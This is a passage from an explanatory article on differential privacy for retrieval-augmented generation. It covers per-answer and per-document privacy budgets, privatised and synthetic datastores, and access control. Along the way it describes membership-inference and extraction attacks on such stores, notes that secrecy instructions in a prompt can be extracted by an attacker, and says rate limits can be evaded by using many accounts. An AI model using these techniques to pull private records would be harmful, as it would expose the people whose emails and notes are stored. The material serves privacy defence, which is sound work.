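$$\max(2, d_k) + \text{noise} - c > 2.$$

The constant $c$ is large enough that the noise exceeds it with probability δ. The program releases the top $k$ words if the test passes and nothing if it fails. The model then writes the final answer from the question and any released keywords, without seeing the documents again.

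Suppose "marigold" appears in only one of the 80 answers. If it were among the top $k$ words, the gap would be at most 1, so the test would pass only if the noise exceeded $c$. At δ = 0.0001, the value used in the experiments, that happens at most once in 10,000 questions. The protection is weaker if ten replies quote the email to Tom, because "marigold" could then appear in ten answers and look like common knowledge.

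Tang and Wang tested DP-KSA on 100 questions from each of two trivia collections, with Wikipedia standing in for the private store. They scored each answer by how closely its words matched a reference answer. On the first collection, Llama 3.2 3B scored 21.7 without documents, 22.6 at ε = 2 and 25.2 at ε = 8. At ε = 1, DP-KSA often did no better on this collection than the model alone. On the second, Llama's score rose from 55.1 without documents to 56.9 at ε = 5.

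These gains are small for 100 questions, and the conditions were favourable. Most of the correct answers were only one to four tokens long, and Wikipedia often repeats a fact on several pages, while few facts in a company's mail are repeated that often.

### A thousand questions

The ε of DP-KSA covers one answer. Under basic composition, where the losses simply add up, 1,000 answers at ε = 2 and δ = 0.0001 give

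$$\varepsilon = 1{,}000 \times 2 = 2{,}000, \qquad \delta = 1{,}000 \times 0.0001 = 0.1.$$

This guarantees practically nothing. To keep the total at ε = 10, the company would have to limit each answer to ε = 0.01, a hundredth of the level at which DP-KSA had already stopped helping on one collection. Better general accounting lowers the total very little at these settings. *From One Query to Many* calculates that for 100 answers at ε = 2, the tightest general bound is about 192, compared with 200 from simple addition. Analyzing the particular algorithm might give a lower total.

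The sum counts every question as if it could reveal something about the email to Tom. Most questions have nothing to do with that email, and a system that tracks privacy loss separately for each email can take advantage of this.

### A budget for each document

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PRIVATE-RAG*, give every document its own budget. In their first method, MuRAG, only documents whose relevance to a question passes a fixed threshold take part in answering it, and each of them pays ε for that question. Once a document has spent its budget, the system stops retrieving it. If each document can pay $M$ times, then however many questions people ask,

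$$\varepsilon_{\text{total}} = M \times \varepsilon_{\text{question}}.$$

The system writes its answer from up to 50 of these documents. It splits them into groups, and the model proposes a next word using each group. A noisy test checks whether the proposed words agree with the word the model would have written without any documents. If they do, the system uses the model's own word. Otherwise it chooses by a noisy vote among the proposed words, which uses more of the privacy budget.

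A fixed threshold lets in too many documents for some questions, and every document let in uses up privacy budget. The second method, MuRAG-Ada, uses part of the budget to choose a threshold for each question. It keeps a noisy count of documents, starting with the most relevant, and stops when the count is about high enough. For questions that need overlapping documents, this raised the share of retrieved documents that were among the 50 most relevant from 17.6% to 40.7%.

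With $M$ = 1 and a total ε of 10, both methods usually answered 100 questions better than a model without documents. Counting every question against every document's privacy budget required an ε above 1,000 for similar accuracy. Wu and colleagues also used 30 questions about each patient-doctor conversation to try to detect whether it was in the store. The attack's AUC fell from about 0.6 to about 0.5, which is no better than guessing. *From One Query to Many* points out that ε = 10 would allow an AUC of up to 0.99995, so the guarantee doesn't explain this result, and the same method might do worse on another store.

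At $M = 1$, each document can contribute to only one answer. By the survey's calculation, if questions arrive at random, a document relevant to one question in a hundred has an even chance of being used up after about 70 questions, and one relevant to a quarter of all questions after fewer than three. The first employee to ask about the server might get a good answer and the second a worse one. Wu and colleagues suggest reusing earlier answers as documents, which causes no further privacy loss. That helps with repeated questions, but an attacker who asks about everything could still exhaust the budgets and leave the staff with an almost empty store.

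### A store privatised once

Abouelenein and Torki (2026), in *Differentially Private Datastore Generation for Retrieval-Augmented Inference*, use the whole privacy budget before anyone queries the datastore. Their datastore is for sorting text into categories, so each record is a vector with a label. For example, the vector might represent an email, and the label might be the team that should handle it.

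The program first draws 24 random planes through the space of vectors. Which side of each plane an email lies on determines its bucket, so similar emails tend to share one. The program repeats this with four independent sets of planes, giving $T$ = 4 tables of buckets, and counts the labels in each bucket. One email adds 1 to one count in each table, so the program adds Laplace noise of scale

$$\frac{T}{\varepsilon}$$

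to every count, including those in empty buckets. The company releases only the planes and the noisy counts. To sort a new email, software finds its bucket in each table, adds up the four sets of counts and picks the label with the highest total.

At ε = 5 the noise has a scale of 0.8, so a bucket with 40 emails for the returns team still clearly points to that team. If only one earlier email asked about import duty, a similar question can get at most four votes from it, and the noise might well outweigh them. At ε = 1 the scale is 4, and those votes would probably be lost.

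The researchers tested the method on seven datasets. The table shows results for two of them, TREC (questions sorted into six types) and DBpedia (encyclopedia entries in 14 categories). It also shows results for a membership attack on the DBpedia store, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| ε | Average drop in accuracy (points) | TREC accuracy | DBpedia accuracy | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
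| No DP | – | 94.4% | 98.8% | 70.2% |
| 8 | 2.0 | 90.0% | 96.4% | 60.0% |
| 5 | 2.6 | 87.4% | 95.4% | 57.2% |
| 3 | 3.4 | 84.2% | 93.6% | 53.6% |
| 1 | 5.0 | 74.4% | 87.9% | – |

The total for this store stays at ε = 5 no matter how many questions it answers. Each answer uses only the noisy counts, not the original emails, so by post-processing it adds nothing to the total. But each time the company rebuilds the store to include new mail, it adds another 5 to the total for every email that stays. The company also loses the easy deletion that made a store attractive, since deleting Dana's email from the originals doesn't change counts it has already released.

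The method works well partly because the store no longer contains any text. A system could use the store to forward an email about a server to the right team, but not to explain how to restart the server.

### When one email holds the answer

Suppose an employee needs a supplier's seven-digit account number, which appears in only one email. Without that email, the system would guess the number correctly one time in ten million. With it, the same limit that makes private models miss rare cases applies:

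$$\Pr[\text{right answer}] \le e^{\varepsilon} \times 10^{-7} + \delta.$$

At ε = 10, the system could answer correctly at most about 0.2% of the time if δ is negligible. To be right nine times in ten, it would need an ε of at least 16, which would guarantee almost no privacy for facts that are easy to guess. A better algorithm can't avoid this limit, which applies equally to an attacker and to an employee with a good reason to ask.

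DP therefore works for questions whose answers many documents share, such as what customers complain about most, but works very badly for looking up a particular email. *From One Query to Many* explains that it also prevents the system from showing its sources. If the email to Tom is not in the store, the chance of displaying it is zero, so DP limits that chance to at most δ when the email is there.

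Defences without a guarantee can run into the same difficulty. *RAG-CT* (2026) describes a detector that treats a question as suspicious when one record matches it far better than any other, based on the observation that ordinary questions tend to match several related records. But a question from the employee who needs the account number would also match just one record, so the detector might block a legitimate request.

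### Letting people search only what they may read

Access control avoids this difficulty because the results depend on who is asking. The software checks the person's permissions before it searches and leaves out every record they couldn't open. Tom can then ask about the server and get the full answer from his own email, while a contractor's search excludes it. The check has to come before retrieval, because if the system retrieved the email and told the model to keep it secret, an attacker could still extract the text from the prompt.

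Access control best suits an internal assistant, where the main threats are outsiders and curious colleagues. Someone who steals Tom's password could extract Tom's mailbox but not all 500,000 emails. Access control can't stop a permitted reader from misusing what they find, and it fails if the company sets permissions too broadly. It also gives Dana no say, since she isn't the sender or the recipient.

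Operators can also limit the number of questions per account. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* notes that an attacker can get around such limits by spreading the questions over many accounts. If attacks improve, the operator can tighten the limits or withdraw the service, which isn't possible with released weights. The attacker still keeps every answer already given.

### Synthetic emails and public text

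Permissions are less useful when the people asking have no right to see any original record, as with a public chatbot based on patients' notes. The operator could fill the store with synthetic documents instead. DP-SynRAG, the method of Mori and colleagues, first groups documents by their keywords, using noisy counts. The model then rephrases all the documents in a group together. To choose each token, the program limits how much any one document can affect the scores of the possible tokens, adds up the scores across the group, and uses the totals to draw one token at random. The resulting text contains what the documents in the group have in common.

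Building this store uses privacy budget only once, so the guarantee protects against an untargeted attacker with unlimited queries. On three datasets, the store mostly did better than earlier DP systems that add noise to each answer. But small groups of documents often produce nearly random text, which the software tries to filter out, so a subject that only one document mentions will probably disappear. Wu and colleagues tried another way of making synthetic documents, and in many of their tests it did worse than using no documents, even at ε = 200. They think it reproduced the general character of the collection but not its facts.

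A store built only from public text has no private records for an attacker to extract. It suits a chatbot that answers general questions, but not one that must answer questions about a company's own business. The model may still leak private data from its weights, and *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy* (2026) uses a public store to study this leakage. It fills the store with 200,000 Wikipedia passages, after checking that Wikipedia's text contains none of the 168,202 email addresses and 23,878 phone numbers in the Enron emails. If the system outputs one of these addresses or numbers, the model must have memorised or guessed it. A company that has fine-tuned a model on its mail therefore can't make that model safe by giving it a public store.
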